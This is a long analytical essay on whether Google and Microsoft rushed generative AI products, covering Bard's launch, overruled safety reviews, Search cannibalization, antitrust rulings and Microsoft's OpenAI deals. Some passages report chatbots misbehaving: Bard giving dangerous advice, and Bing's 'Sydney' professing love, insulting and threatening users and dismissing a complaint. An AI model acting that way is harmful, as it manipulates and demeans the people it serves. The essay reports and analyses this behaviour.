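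The same slides set different safety standards for different products. For the chatbot version of Search, the priorities were to get facts right, ensure safety and remove misinformation. For the other products, Google planned to curb hateful, dangerous or false output without necessarily preventing it. Being most careful with Search would fit a fear of damaging Google's most valuable product, but Google may also have expected more people to rely on answers from Search than on a tool for making wallpaper.

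Google also pushed the staff who check whether products are fair and ethical to approve AI projects faster, through a "Green Lane" initiative that Android Authority described, citing the Times. Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, met research and safety executives on the company's Advanced Technology Review Council and told them that Pichai was pressing hard for releases. Jen Gennai, the director of Google's Responsible Innovation group, attended the meeting. In a recording the Times heard, she recalled Walker's message as "This is the company priority", followed by "What are your concerns? Let's get in line." She said some of the executives replied that they would maintain safety standards. Communications Today's *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution* reprints this account.

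Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice president, led the work on the chatbot. In 2025, Wired reconstructed the effort from interviews with Hsiao and more than 50 other current and former employees. According to Quartz's summary, Google gave the team a hundred days to build a competitor to ChatGPT, and Hsiao described the aim as "quality over speed, but fast". Google set this deadline before anyone had tested the product, which suggests that competition was driving the schedule. The evidence is only moderate, because most software projects have deadlines and a manager can postpone a launch if the tests go badly.

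### One wrong answer in February

Google announced the chatbot, which it now called Bard, before the public could use it. On Thursday 2 February 2023, Microsoft invited journalists to an event the following Tuesday, where it would show a version of its Bing search engine built on OpenAI's technology. Google made its announcement on the Monday, the day before the event. In *An important next step on our AI journey*, Pichai (2023) wrote that "trusted testers" would get Bard first and the public "in the coming weeks".

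Search Engine Land's *Alternative facts?*, whose writer had a colleague among Microsoft's guests, says Google was undoubtedly trying to upstage the event. Reid denied it at the antitrust trial that autumn. Bloomberg Law's *Google VP Says Bard Chatbot Wasn’t Rushed Out to Beat Microsoft* (2023) reports that she conceded Bard had given a wrong answer at its unveiling but rejected the government lawyer's claim that Google had rushed it out.

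Pichai had given staff a more specific explanation in March. He said that once Google decided to let outsiders test Bard, news of it could leak, so the company wanted to present it first. That is plausible even if Microsoft's event determined the exact day. The press had reported Microsoft's plans for Bing by early January, which gave Google about a month to prepare a response. In any case, an announcement is weaker evidence of racing than a release, because it takes little effort and gives no one a product to use.

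The announcement went badly. Google's promotional material showed Bard claiming that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, but astronomers had taken one with another telescope in 2004. Alphabet's shares fell by almost 9%, reducing its market value by about $100 billion. Elias (2023), in *Google execs tell employees in testy all-hands meeting*, attributed the fall to wider disappointment among investors, who were hoping for more from Google now that Microsoft was competing in earnest. The effect of the error is hard to separate from that of this disappointment, but the episode fits Dean's warning that a mistake would do more harm to Google than to a start-up. Microsoft's demonstration that week also contained factual errors.

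Google's employees called the announcement "rushed", "botched" and "un-Googley". At a company meeting on 2 March, one asked why search should be the first big use of a system that is good at sounding human but poor at facts. Jack Krawczyk, Bard's product lead, replied that "Bard is not search", but admitted that Google couldn't stop people from using it for search. The February announcement had said that Google would bring its AI advances to its products "starting with Search". Another employee complained that launching AI looked like "a knee-jerk reaction without a strategy". Pichai disagreed, saying that Google had worked on AI for a long time.

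Fortune (2023) reported that Bard opened to the public on 21 March, 111 days after ChatGPT, with a waiting list and only in the United States and Britain at first. Google labelled it an experiment. In February the company had said Bard would run on a "lightweight" version of LaMDA, which needed much less computing power, according to the World Economic Forum's *Google just revealed its long-awaited ChatGPT rival* (2023).

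### Did Google overrule its safety reviewers?

A month after Bard opened, Bloomberg published a report based on internal documents and the accounts of 18 current and former Google workers. Insurance Journal reprinted it as *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023). Google had asked employees to try Bard before the launch, and one called it "a pathological liar". Another said that Bard, when asked how to land a plane, regularly gave advice that would lead to a crash. A third said its answers about scuba diving would probably cause serious injury or death. In February an employee wrote in an internal group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message, and many of them agreed.

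Companies ask staff to test products in order to collect complaints like these, and every chatbot of the time would have produced some. The complaints don't show how often Bard gave dangerous advice or whether engineers fixed the faults before the launch. Some employees told Bloomberg that the checks were sufficient and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots.

The formal review is stronger evidence, because its purpose was to judge whether Bard was ready. Two members of Gennai's team assessed Bard in March and recommended that Google block the launch. People familiar with the process told the Times that Gennai then removed the recommendation from the document and played down the risks. Bloomberg's sources likewise said she overruled the evaluation.

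Gennai disputed this. She told the Times that the reviewers were not supposed to give an opinion on whether to proceed, because Bard was an experiment. She said she had "corrected inaccurate assumptions" and added further risks. She told Bloomberg that the decision wasn't hers alone, and that she had passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited launch with more training, stronger guardrails and disclaimers. Google told Bloomberg that responsible AI remained a top priority.

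Even by Gennai's account, the specialists thought Bard wasn't ready and more senior people launched it anyway. The dispute is about whether she softened the specialists' report and whether they were entitled to make a recommendation. Gennai said that calling Bard an experiment took the decision about whether to launch it away from the people who had examined it. Employees told Bloomberg that Google's leaders also used the word because they thought the public might forgive an experiment's faults.

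In Google's favour, Gennai says that research leaders took part in the final decision, so businesspeople did not simply overrule the researchers. Researchers had disagreed about the chatbot from the beginning. De Freitas and Shazeer, who built it, wanted to release it years earlier, while Gebru's paper warned about models of the same kind.

The change in Google's standard is clearest in a December meeting, about three months before Bard's launch. Google scores its products on several measures before launch, and Gennai told her group that it might have to compromise on some of them to release products faster. Child safety would still need 100%, but fairness, Google's term for reducing bias, might not need 99%, and "80, 85 percent, or something" could be enough.

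### Competitive fear or an honest change of mind?

People who argue that Google was protecting its existing products usually say that the threat had grown enormously while the model had hardly changed. The claim about the threat is well supported, but the one about the model is less certain because Google did work on Bard that winter. Outside testers used it, and the company asked all its employees to spend a few hours checking and rewriting bad answers. Google also said it had improved LaMDA's accuracy and safety over the years. Without scores from before and after, outsiders can't tell how much better the March product was than the one Dean had thought unready in December, but it hadn't improved enough to satisfy the two reviewers.

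The best defence of Google's leaders is that ChatGPT's success was new evidence about the risks. Before November 2022 the best-known public experiment with a chatbot was Tay. By the following spring an estimated 100 million people a month were using ChatGPT. An executive who had refused to release LaMDA for fear of another Tay could honestly conclude that the fear had been exaggerated. Google told the Journal that it often reassesses the conditions for releasing products, and that with so much excitement about the technology it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect. Google's reference to excitement could mean either that the public had become more tolerant or that competitors were getting ahead.

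The timing counts against this defence. The review council met to discuss Google's AI plans less than two weeks after ChatGPT's release, and the code red and Gennai's talk of lower scores came before the end of December. A few weeks were enough to learn that people enjoyed chatbots and forgave their mistakes, but not whether people would come to harm by following bad advice, become too attached to a chatbot, or use one to harass others on a large scale. Gennai's team had documented risks of that kind. ChatGPT's release therefore soon gave Google reason to expect less embarrassment from a launch, but it offered much less evidence about how much a launch would hurt other people.

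The public's patience with OpenAI also didn't guarantee patience with Google. Dean had said so in December, and the reaction to the February announcement supported him. Google's market value fell by $100 billion after one wrong answer, which was a reason to slow down if its leaders were guided mainly by what people would tolerate from Google. They did respond, by insisting that Bard wasn't search and by limiting who could use it at first, but they still opened it six weeks later, within the period Pichai had promised. Investors may have been punishing Google for being late as much as for being wrong, in which case the fall would have given it reasons both to slow down and to hurry.

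Two facts are hard to explain if Google was only protecting its existing products. It refused to give outside researchers access, even though this posed no threat to Search, and, if Lemoine is right, it nearly released LaMDA in May 2022, when no rival chatbot was taking its users. Fear of harm or embarrassment explains both facts better than fear of lost clicks.

However, the explanations people gave inside Google that winter don't fit well with the idea that the company had changed its judgment of whether the technology was ready. Gennai spoke of the pace of releases and Walker of the company's priority. In the remarks that reporters obtained, neither said ChatGPT had shown the technology to be safer than Google had thought. Google also told one AI group to treat answering ChatGPT as a priority, in a memo that CNBC was the first to report (Fortune, 2023). Journalists chose these fragments,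 often from people unhappy with the launch, and a complete record might include more talk of evidence. But the fragments date from the time of the decisions and agree with one another.

Much of the other evidence fits both explanations. Managers would have kept Bard separate from Search whether they feared losing advertising revenue or giving users false answers. Using a smaller model saved money and made it easier to offer Bard to more people.

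It is hard to say how long Google would have waited without ChatGPT. Nemade is convinced that it would not have released the technology, but he had stopped working on the chatbot in 2020. Reid said that Google had been running internal demonstrations of Search with generated answers since early 2022, so some kind of launch was in preparation. Google's engineers also faced a good deal of bureaucracy. One former employee told Bloomberg that before the code red they often struggled to get access to the company's best models and would start by experimenting with other companies' models instead. Some of the delay may therefore have been unintended, a result of the kind of organizational trouble that Henderson and Clark described.

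ChatGPT's clearest effect was on the release date. Google already had the model, and it didn't merge its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, until April 2023, after Bard had opened. To meet the new date, Google's leaders relaxed the safety standards that would have delayed the launch, but kept the requirement for child safety at 100%. They treated the reviewers' objections as risks to manage after the launch instead of reasons to postpone it.

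## Has Google been willing to undercut its own Search business?

Google has accepted some damage to Search, its most valuable product, but it has moved gradually and kept the page of links and ads as the normal way to search. While Google was launching Bard, its managers insisted that the chatbot was separate from Search. Putting generated answers into Search itself was a bigger risk to ad revenue. Google has added them in three steps since May 2023, and in October 2026 it told investors that the newest version earns less per query than ordinary search.

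### From a voluntary trial to AI Overviews

In May 2023, seven weeks after Bard opened, Google announced the Search Generative Experience, a trial that showed a written answer above the usual links to people in the United States who signed up.

The threat behind this first step came from Microsoft as much as from ChatGPT. That April, The New York Times reported that Google had learned Samsung might make Bing the default search engine on its phones. The Samsung contract brought Google an estimated $3 billion a year, and a similar contract with Apple was worth about $20 billion. Some employees panicked, according to internal messages the newspaper obtained. At the time, Google had more than 160 people working full time on new AI features for Search. Samsung ultimately kept Google as the default.

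Google kept ads in their usual places around the generated answers and didn't publish the trial's effect on ad revenue. Computing costs were a more obvious problem. Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, told Reuters in February 2023 that an exchange with a large language model probably cost ten times as much as a keyword search. Pichai said Google cut the cost of producing the answers by 80% between the start of the trial and April 2024. Google may therefore have kept the trial going for a year to wait for cheaper answers rather than to protect its ads.

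In May 2024 Google made the answers part of ordinary Search for everyone in the United States, under the name AI Overviews. OpenAI had shown a new model the day before, and the press had reported that it was working on a search product. This timing is only weak evidence that Google was responding to OpenAI, because Google announced the launch at its developer conference, which it holds every May.

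Within days, users were sharing screenshots of absurd answers. One AI Overview recommended adding glue to pizza sauce to stop the cheese sliding off, which came from an old joke on the forum Reddit. Another recommended eating a small rock every day, which came from the satirical newspaper The Onion. Reid, by then the head of Search, published an explanation at the end of the month. She said some screenshots were fake and hardly anyone had asked about eating rocks before the answer became famous. She also said Google had made more than a dozen changes, such as relying less on satire and forum posts and showing no AI Overview for some kinds of question.

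The search-marketing company BrightEdge found that AI Overviews appeared on about 15% of the searches it tracked that June, compared with 84% during the trial. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since people in the trial had asked to see generated answers. Still, Google showed the feature less often while its competitors were advancing, which is how a firm guided by research judgment should respond to bad results. This defence of Google is weakened because the public found the bad results after Google had tested the feature for a year. The retreat was also short, as Google added six countries in August and more than a hundred in October, when it also began placing ads inside the answers on American phones.

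AI Overviews don't seem to have cost Google much advertising revenue. Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, said in April 2025 that searches with an AI Overview earned about as much as those without one. Other websites' losses are clearer. The Pew Research Center followed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits with an AI summary and 15% of visits without one.

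Google could answer more questions without losing many ad clicks partly because most of its AI answers appeared on searches for information, which advertisers value least. Semrush, a company that sells search data, found in early 2025 that nearly nine in ten searches with an AI Overview were of this kind. The pattern is consistent with Google protecting its ads, but also with Google only trying to be useful, because a written summary helps more with a question about kidney stones than with a search for cheap flights.

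### Eddy Cue's testimony and the launch of AI Mode

The first prominent sign that people were searching less came from Apple. Eddy Cue, who runs Apple's services business, testified in the US government's antitrust case against Google on 7 May 2025 that searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen for the first time the month before. He attributed the fall to people using AI instead. He expected AI search services to eventually replace ordinary search engines and said Apple would probably offer some of them in Safari.

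Alphabet's shares fell by more than 7% that day, which took about $150 billion off its market value. Google replied within hours that the total number of searches was still growing, including searches from Apple devices.

Both statements could be true. Cue spoke about one browser, and iPhone owners can also search through Google's own app or Chrome. He also had a reason to stress the threat to Google, because the court was deciding whether to ban the payments Google makes to be Safari's default search engine. Apple could hope to keep that money if the judge thought AI was already creating competition, and Cue admitted he had lost sleep over the prospect of losing it. But Apple can see how many searches Safari sends out, and a false statement under oath would have been a serious risk. His figure is good evidence that habits were changing on the iPhone, but much weaker evidence about Google's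 total searches.

Two weeks later Google announced that everyone in the United States would get AI Mode, which replaces the results page with a conversation. Google had been testing AI Mode since March, so the launch can't have been a response to Cue's testimony. Google's stated reason for the tests was that its heaviest users wanted AI answers to more of their searches. It didn't mention that ChatGPT had begun offering web search to all its users in February.

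AI Mode put more revenue at risk than AI Overviews did. An AI Overview appears on a results page that still has room for the usual ads, but AI Mode replaces that page with a conversation. Google announced tests of ads in AI Mode the same week but didn't say how much the feature earned. By late August, Google had extended AI Mode to about 180 countries.

Over the same period, Google made AI Mode easier to reach. *Is AI Mode doomed?* (Rijo, 2026) describes a June 2025 test of an AI Mode button inside the search bar and a worldwide test in December that let phone users go straight from an AI Overview into AI Mode. In July 2026, Pichai (2026) described the two features as "one seamless search experience" in *Q2 2026 earnings call*. AI Mode had more than a billion users by then.

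For more than a year after the launch, the revenue figures gave Google no reason to slow down. Search revenue grew 10% in the first quarter of 2025, and growth rose every quarter until it reached 19% in the first quarter of 2026. Any loss from AI Mode was too small to show up against the other sources of Search growth.

### How the antitrust court treated chatbots

The case in which Cue testified began as a dispute about search engines. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly, partly by paying Apple, Samsung and others to make its search engine the default. Witnesses at the remedy hearing the following spring included people from OpenAI and the AI search company Perplexity. In his decision of 2 September 2025, Mehta wrote that generative AI had "changed the course of this case".

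Mehta treated chatbots as the competitors most likely to replace search engines, though he didn't find that they had already done so. This led him to be lenient with Google in some ways and strict in others. He refused to make Google sell Chrome or to ban its payments for default placement, partly because AI companies were already attracting huge investment and were better placed to challenge Google than any search engine had been for years. But he banned exclusive contracts for the Gemini app as well as for Search, so that Google couldn't use the methods it had used in search to win the chatbot market. He also ordered Google to share some of its search index and data on users' behaviour with qualified competitors, which can include AI companies, and to sell them search results.

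Alphabet's shares rose by about 9% the next day. A later order limited Google's default contracts to one year. Google appealed in January 2026 and asked Mehta to suspend the data-sharing in the meantime. The Justice Department appealed in February. The appeals could make Google's obligations lighter or heavier.

Opening Search to rivals could either weaken Google's motive to defend it or sharpen it. In the earlier worked example, an incumbent gained 10 + 70p from launching a new product, where p was the chance that a rival would launch, and it launched when that gain exceeded a cost of 40. Suppose a court order lets small search engines take 20 of the incumbent's profit, with either the old or the new product, as long as the main rival stays out. The incumbent now earns 90 if it launches. If it waits, it earns 80 without the rival's launch and 30 with it. The gain from launching becomes

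90 − (80 − 50p) = 10 + 50p.

Because the incumbent has less to protect, it launches only if p is above 0.6, up from 0.43. But the same order gives the main rival better data, which may raise p. The incumbent still waits if p rises from 0.3 to 0.5, and launches if p rises to 0.7.

Mehta's order seems more likely to strengthen Google's motive to protect Search than to weaken it. Google kept Chrome, the right to pay for default placement and most of its search revenue, so it still has a lot to defend. The order also offers AI companies help with a real weakness, since few of them have a search index nearly as good as Google's. One-year contracts give Apple and Samsung a regular chance to bring in a chatbot. The order's effect on Google's behaviour is hard to see, though, because AI Mode was already available in most of the world before the ruling.

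### The third quarter of 2026

Alphabet published the first official evidence of a cost to its Search business on 28 October 2026. Search revenue for the third quarter was $63.35 billion, almost unchanged from $63.3 billion in the second. It was up 12% from a year earlier, after growth of 19% and 17% in the two previous quarters. Yet Pichai said the number of searches was growing faster than at any time in five years.

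On the call with investors, Schindler said that AI Mode queries had grown strongly and that this had affected revenue because of "the lower monetization we were seeing in AI Mode". Forrester (2026), in *Google Search Queries Hit a Five-Year High, and Search Revenue Didn’t Follow*, points out that earlier arguments about AI and search revenue had relied on outside estimates, many from companies with something to sell. Here a Google executive was naming AI Mode as a cause of slower growth in Google's own accounts. (Forrester, as he discloses, runs a company that measures how visible businesses are in AI answers.)

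Schindler gave three other causes and called exchange rates the largest single one. He also said that some Asian retailers had cut their advertising after the European Union ended a customs exemption for cheap imports, and that media companies were spending less than they had during the football World Cup. Ashkenazi, the finance chief, added that growth looked slower because it was being compared with the same quarter of 2025, when Search had already begun to speed up.

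Forrester argues that all of these will fade, while the effect of AI Mode will grow as more people use it, at least until Google earns more from ads in the answers. He also doubts that exchange rates explain most of the slowdown. Across Alphabet, they went from adding about a point of growth in the second quarter to subtracting slightly in the third. He estimates that they account for one or two of the five points of growth that Search lost, unless Search is much more exposed to currency than the rest of the company.

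Figures from Alphabet's quarterly filing support him. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* that paid clicks on Google's own services rose 8% in the third quarter and 11% over the first nine months, while the average price per click rose 4% in both periods. Growth in paid clicks must therefore have been about 12% or 13% in the first half of the year. Exchange rates change what a click is worth in dollars but have little direct effect on how many people click, so most of the slowdown probably had other causes. The percentages are rounded, which leaves room for a currency effect of about the size Forrester suggests. They also don't separate the effect of AI Mode from those of the World Cup or the Asian retailers, and they include clicks in Gmail, Maps and the Play store.

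AI Mode can increase Google's revenue even if it earns less per query than ordinary search. Suppose Google handles 100 ordinary searches that earn an average of 10 cents each, or $10 in total, and then adds 20 AI Mode queries that earn 4 cents each. Revenue rises to $10.80 if all 20 are questions people wouldn't otherwise have asked Google, but falls to $8.80 if they all replace ordinary searches. Revenue stays at $10 if 40% of the AI Mode queries replace ordinary searches, because AI Mode earns 40% as much per query. In general, AI Mode adds to revenue when the percentage of its queries that replace ordinary searches is lower than its earnings per query as a percentage of ordinary search's.

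Google has published neither number. Schindler's statement suggests some replacement, since extra queries would have added to revenue even if each earned little. The rapid growth in searches is weak evidence of how much, because people tend to ask follow-up questions in a conversation, so a task that used to take one search may now take four. Forrester also questions what the total now counts.

The calculation also leaves out what would have happened without AI Mode. If someone would otherwise have asked ChatGPT, the 4 cents are a gain for Google, even though its accounts show a 10-cent search turning into a 4-cent one. To measure the cost of cannibalization, Google would have to know how many people AI Mode kept from leaving. It could estimate this by withholding the feature from a random group of users and seeing how many left, but it has released no such result.

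### Why the share price can't settle the question

Alphabet's shares fell 12.6% the day after the results, their worst day since the company went public in 2004. The fall erased about $482 billion of market value. But slower growth in Search was only one of several disappointments in the results.

| Third quarter of 2026 | Analysts expected | Alphabet reported |
|---|---|---|
| Search revenue | about $65.0bn | $63.35bn |
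| Total revenue | $127.97bn | $127.58bn |
| Earnings per share | about $3.01 | $2.12 |
| Free cash flow | about −$2.7bn | −$9.07bn |

Search revenue fell about $1.6 billion short of forecasts, four times the shortfall in Alphabet's total revenue, so the other businesses together must have done better than analysts expected. It was the second quarter in a row in which Search missed forecasts.

But the miss on earnings had little to do with Search. The loss on Alphabet's investments in other companies cut earnings per share by 55 cents, Huamani reported, more than half of the shortfall. A year earlier, such investments had gained $10.73 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Operating income, which excludes these gains and losses, rose 30%.

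Free cash flow is the cash a company has left after paying its running costs and investing in things like buildings and equipment. A negative figure means Alphabet spent more than its businesses brought in. Much of the spending went on data centres that serve cloud customers as well as Search. Rijo found in the filing that Alphabet had also promised to buy $924.4 billion of chips, electricity and other supplies in the years ahead. The same filing records a $5.2 billion payment of a European fine over Google's Android phone software. If Google paid the fine during the quarter and analysts hadn't allowed for it, it would account for most of the gap between expected and actual cash flow.

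Journalists disagreed about the cause of the fall. *Google parent Alphabet suffers nearly $500B Wall Street wipeout* (Miller, 2026) blamed fears about AI spending. TechSpot's *Alphabet shares plunge over 10%* (2026) blamed the difficulty of making money from AI search, and Marketplace's *Here's why Alphabet stock plummeted today* (2026) pointed to weak ad sales and the missed forecasts. One day's price change can't show which explanation was right.

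Bank of America valued Google's search business alone at about 10 times its earnings, compared with 18.7 times for the average large American company (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Alphabet just had its worst day as a public company*). Investors usually pay so little only when they expect profits to shrink. However, Search has no shares of its own, so the figure depends on how much the bank thinks the rest of Alphabet is worth.

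### Is Google replacing Search or shielding it?

One reading is that Google is undercutting its own Search business to survive. Google knew by October 2026 at the latest that AI Mode earned less per query, and it had spent the previous year and a half encouraging people to use AI Mode. Given the replacement effect, a firm would have little reason to promote the less profitable product unless it feared losing those searches to a rival.

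Pedro Dias, who has worked in search for 20 years, disagrees. *Nothing is on Fire at Google* (Dias, 2026) argues that Google has used AI to protect Search. Google put generated answers on or beside the results page and then moved ads into them. In his view, the real danger to Search is an assistant that compares contracts or books a trip without showing a results page, and Google is furthest behind in building one. He thinks Google lacks the motivation to build such an assistant well because it would make Search optional.

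Dias published his essay a month before the third-quarter results, when Search was still growing by 17%. He argued in part that a defence which pays so well makes a company too comfortable to change. The defence then began to pay less well, but Google didn't retreat. In the week of the results, it brought ads in AI Mode to ten more countries. Some news sites said Google had removed the AI Mode button, based on one user's report that it had disappeared from his browser. He still had the button in other sessions, and the search journalist who first covered his report couldn't reproduce the problem. The expansion of ads is also consistent with Dias's account, since ads make AI Mode more like Search.

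Dias's evidence about computing power is less convincing. Google has rented its AI chips to other companies while its own coding models were short of resources. One customer, Anthropic, had reportedly committed to spend $200 billion on Google's cloud and chips over five years. Dias takes this as a sign that Google prefers safe income to the risk of building something new. But Anthropic makes the kind of assistant that he says threatens Search, and a company whose main aim was to protect Search would hesitate to sell it the computing power to grow. Google seems to be putting its cloud business ahead of its own models, which may be short-sighted but doesn't protect Search.

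Google's assistants could also be weak because it has been unable to build better ones. By Dias's own account, Google tried to improve its next large model's coding by changing the training data, was disappointed with the result and missed its promised launch date. Co-founder Sergey Brin told staff they must "urgently bridge the gap" with Anthropic's Claude. This would be surprising at a company that didn't want to succeed, although companies do sometimes praise a project in memos while denying it resources.

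The Gemini app is the best counterexample to Dias's view, and he acknowledges its strength. It lets people get answers without visiting Google's results page, and it passed a billion monthly users in August 2026. Dias cites figures from the research company Comscore showing that Gemini's share of the questions Americans typed into AI assistants rose from 17% in January to 30% in June, while ChatGPT's fell from 70% to 50%. Some of the questions people asked Gemini would otherwise have gone to Search, but the fall in ChatGPT's share suggests that many would have gone to OpenAI.

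Dias's argument is stronger when applied to the results page. Google has let people choose AI Mode but hasn't made it the normal way to search. Doing so would put at risk the shopping and travel queries that advertisers pay most for. In September 2025 Logan Kilpatrick, who works on Google's AI products, posted that AI Mode would become the default. Two days later he said he hadn't meant that it was replacing the main search page. More than a year afterwards, people still had to press a button or follow a link from an AI Overview to reach AI Mode.

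## What was Microsoft defending, and what was it attacking?

Microsoft used AI to defend Office and Windows and to attack Google in search. It took its biggest risks in search, where it had little to lose by comparison. Court records also show that even before ChatGPT, Microsoft worried it would come to depend on another company for the most valuable part of its own products.

### Why Microsoft invested in OpenAI

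Microsoft put its first $1 billion into OpenAI in July 2019, after years of doubt. GeekWire, a Seattle news site, reported those doubts after examining more than 200 documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. In 2017 Microsoft's cloud executives declined to supply computing for an OpenAI program to play the video game Dota 2, because Microsoft would have lost too much money. In January 2018 Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, wrote that he had visited OpenAI and seen no immediate breakthrough. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", meaning a supplier of interchangeable AI chips.

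By June 2019 Scott had changed his mind. He explained why in an email to chief executive Satya Nadella and co-founder Bill Gates that is now a court exhibit (Nadella and Scott, *Thoughts on OpenAI*, 2019). Scott had dismissed the AI laboratories while they competed at games, but he began to worry when they used the same computing systems to build language models that Microsoft couldn't easily copy.

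His main example was BERT-large, a Google model that helps software interpret text. It had 340 million parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts during training. Microsoft had Google's design but still needed about six months to train its own version because its infrastructure wasn't good enough. Google had already had the model for at least six months before that, so it had a year to put BERT into products and start on larger models.

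Scott could see the results in those products. Google had just jumped 10 percentage points on one of the measures Microsoft used to compare how well search engines answered questions. Gmail's autocomplete, Scott wrote, was "getting scarily good". Nadella forwarded the email to Amy Hood, the finance chief, to explain "why I want us to do this".

Microsoft was the challenger in one of Scott's two examples, search, but in the other it was defending Outlook, which is part of Office, against Gmail. The readable passages don't mention any lost customers and are mostly about Microsoft's inability to train large models. Scott seems to have feared a general weakness that would hurt Microsoft wherever it competed with Google.

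The blacked-out passages, which cover two of the exhibit's four pages and parts of the others, could change that impression. The email became public through the government's antitrust case against Google, according to Confino (2024) in *A 2019 email from Microsoft’s CTO to CEO Satya Nadella*. Its exhibit number begins with DX, which suggests that Google's lawyers introduced it. The email helps Google argue that Bing lost on quality, because Microsoft's technology chief blames Microsoft's own infrastructure.

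Other documents show more ordinary motives. Hood wrote that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would earn far more from selling it cloud computing than from its share of OpenAI's profits. Gates wanted Microsoft to build its own AI instead. Nadella testified that he and Scott chose OpenAI because they found its work on large language models more promising than the alternatives. That was a research judgment about which method would work, not about whether a product was safe to release.

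### The fear of becoming IBM

In April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release, Microsoft was preparing to invest another $10 billion in OpenAI. Nadella told colleagues in an email that he didn't want Microsoft to become the next IBM, with OpenAI taking the place Microsoft once had.

He was referring to the deal that made Microsoft rich. IBM wanted to release a personal computer quickly in 1981, so it bought most of the parts from other companies and licensed the operating system from Microsoft, then a small firm. Microsoft kept the right to sell the system to others. When Compaq and other manufacturers learned to build compatible machines, customers could run the same programs without buying from IBM. Competition drove down the price of the hardware, and much of the profit went to Microsoft, whose software nearly every machine needed. IBM sold its PC business in 2005.

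In Nadella's comparison, Microsoft had the computers and the customers, while OpenAI made the part that might matter most. He testified in Musk's case in May 2026 that Microsoft had been "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI" and outsourcing much of its core development. GeekWire reports that he called the investment a "one-way door". Microsoft couldn't afford to build one supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI, so it took scarce computing power away from its own AI teams.

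Musk's lawyers chose these documents. Musk accused Microsoft of helping OpenAI abandon its charitable purpose, so they looked for signs of commercial motives. They also showed the jury a January 2023 memo that projected a $92 billion return on Microsoft's total investment of $13 billion. Nadella replied that the return could just as easily have been zero. Messages about safety would have helped Musk's case much less, so their absence from his exhibits is weak evidence that Microsoft's executives ignored the subject.

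Microsoft also pressed OpenAI to earn money. Mira Murati, then an OpenAI vice president, wrote in 2022 notes that the company's most-cited goal was $100 million of revenue. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told employees that Nadella and Scott wanted to see that figure before investing again. In January 2023, when Altman asked when OpenAI should start charging for ChatGPT, Nadella answered that sooner was best. Microsoft could speed up commercial AI this way without launching anything itself.

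### Bing Chat as an attack

On 7 February 2023, Microsoft showed nearly 100 journalists and analysts at its headquarters a version of Bing that could hold a conversation (Oreskovic, 2023, *4 key takeaways after using Microsoft’s OpenAI-powered search*). It ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Google had about 93% of the search market and Bing just over 3%, according to *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he hopes Google is ready to compete* (Bove, 2023). Microsoft's CEO, Satya Nadella, called Google "the 800-pound gorilla" and said he wanted people to know "that we made them dance".

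He told the Financial Times the same week that profit margins in search would "drop forever". He said that any margin was extra income for Microsoft, while Google had to "defend it all".

Suppose, as an illustration, that conversational search earns 20% less profit per user than ordinary search. Bing, with 3% of the market, would need only 3.75% to earn as much as before. Google, with about 93%, would need 116%, which is impossible. The replacement effect, which gives an incumbent a reason to wait, therefore barely applied to Microsoft. Microsoft estimated at the time that each additional percentage point of the search advertising market was worth about $2 billion a year.

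Microsoft had other things to lose, including its reputation with the companies that buy Office. It took that risk, and problems with the chatbot began within days. In a long conversation with Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, the chatbot called itself Sydney, said it loved him and told him he was "not happily married", according to Fortune (2023). Other users reported insults and threats.

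Microsoft said that long conversations could confuse the model. Ten days after the launch, it limited each conversation to five turns, then relaxed the limit in stages. Business Today (2023), which summarized a Wall Street Journal report, says it took several months of work before people could have long conversations without such outbursts. The Journal also reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against rushing GPT-4 into Bing.

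Microsoft restricted the product quickly when the evidence was bad, as a cautious firm should, but some of that evidence was available earlier. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* found that people in India had complained about the same chatbot in November 2022. One wrote on Microsoft's support forum that the chatbot had become rude and, when the user threatened to report it, had replied that nobody would listen. The Decoder's *Microsoft knew the Bing bot was a little weird* concludes that the company knew about the flaws and launched anyway. The forum posts show that Microsoft could have known, but not whether the people who approved the launch had read them or how common the problem was.

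### The test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI had a procedure for catching such problems. In a statement for the British government's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) described a joint Deployment Safety Board, whose processes dated from 2021. The board was to review models above agreed capability levels before their first release. Microsoft cited GPT-4 as one model that had gone through this process.

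The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022 without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* says the magazine drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents.

Microsoft's account of its chatbot tests in India has changed. In February 2023 it told The Verge that Sydney was an old code name for a chat feature, built on earlier models, that it had been testing in India since late 2020. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times that the Indian tests had bypassed the board. Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, at first denied that the tests had used any OpenAI model. The company later acknowledged that some small tests had included results from an early version of what became GPT-4, and that the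 board hadn't reviewed them beforehand. It said the version it launched in 2023 had been through a review.

The users didn't know they were testing an unreleased model, and the board existed to decide whether such a model was ready for them. Still, trying a product on a small group is normally a careful step, and a company might sincerely not consider a small test a release. Semafor pointed out that Microsoft's initial silence about India fell short of its own transparency principle.

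The episode fits poorly with the theory that firms hurry mainly to protect existing profits. Microsoft had almost no search profit to protect, yet it launched a chatbot with serious faults, against its partner's advice. A challenger with a temporary advantage can be in as much of a hurry as a threatened incumbent, and Microsoft's early access to GPT-4 would be worth much less once OpenAI released the model to everyone, which happened five weeks later.

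### What Bing gained

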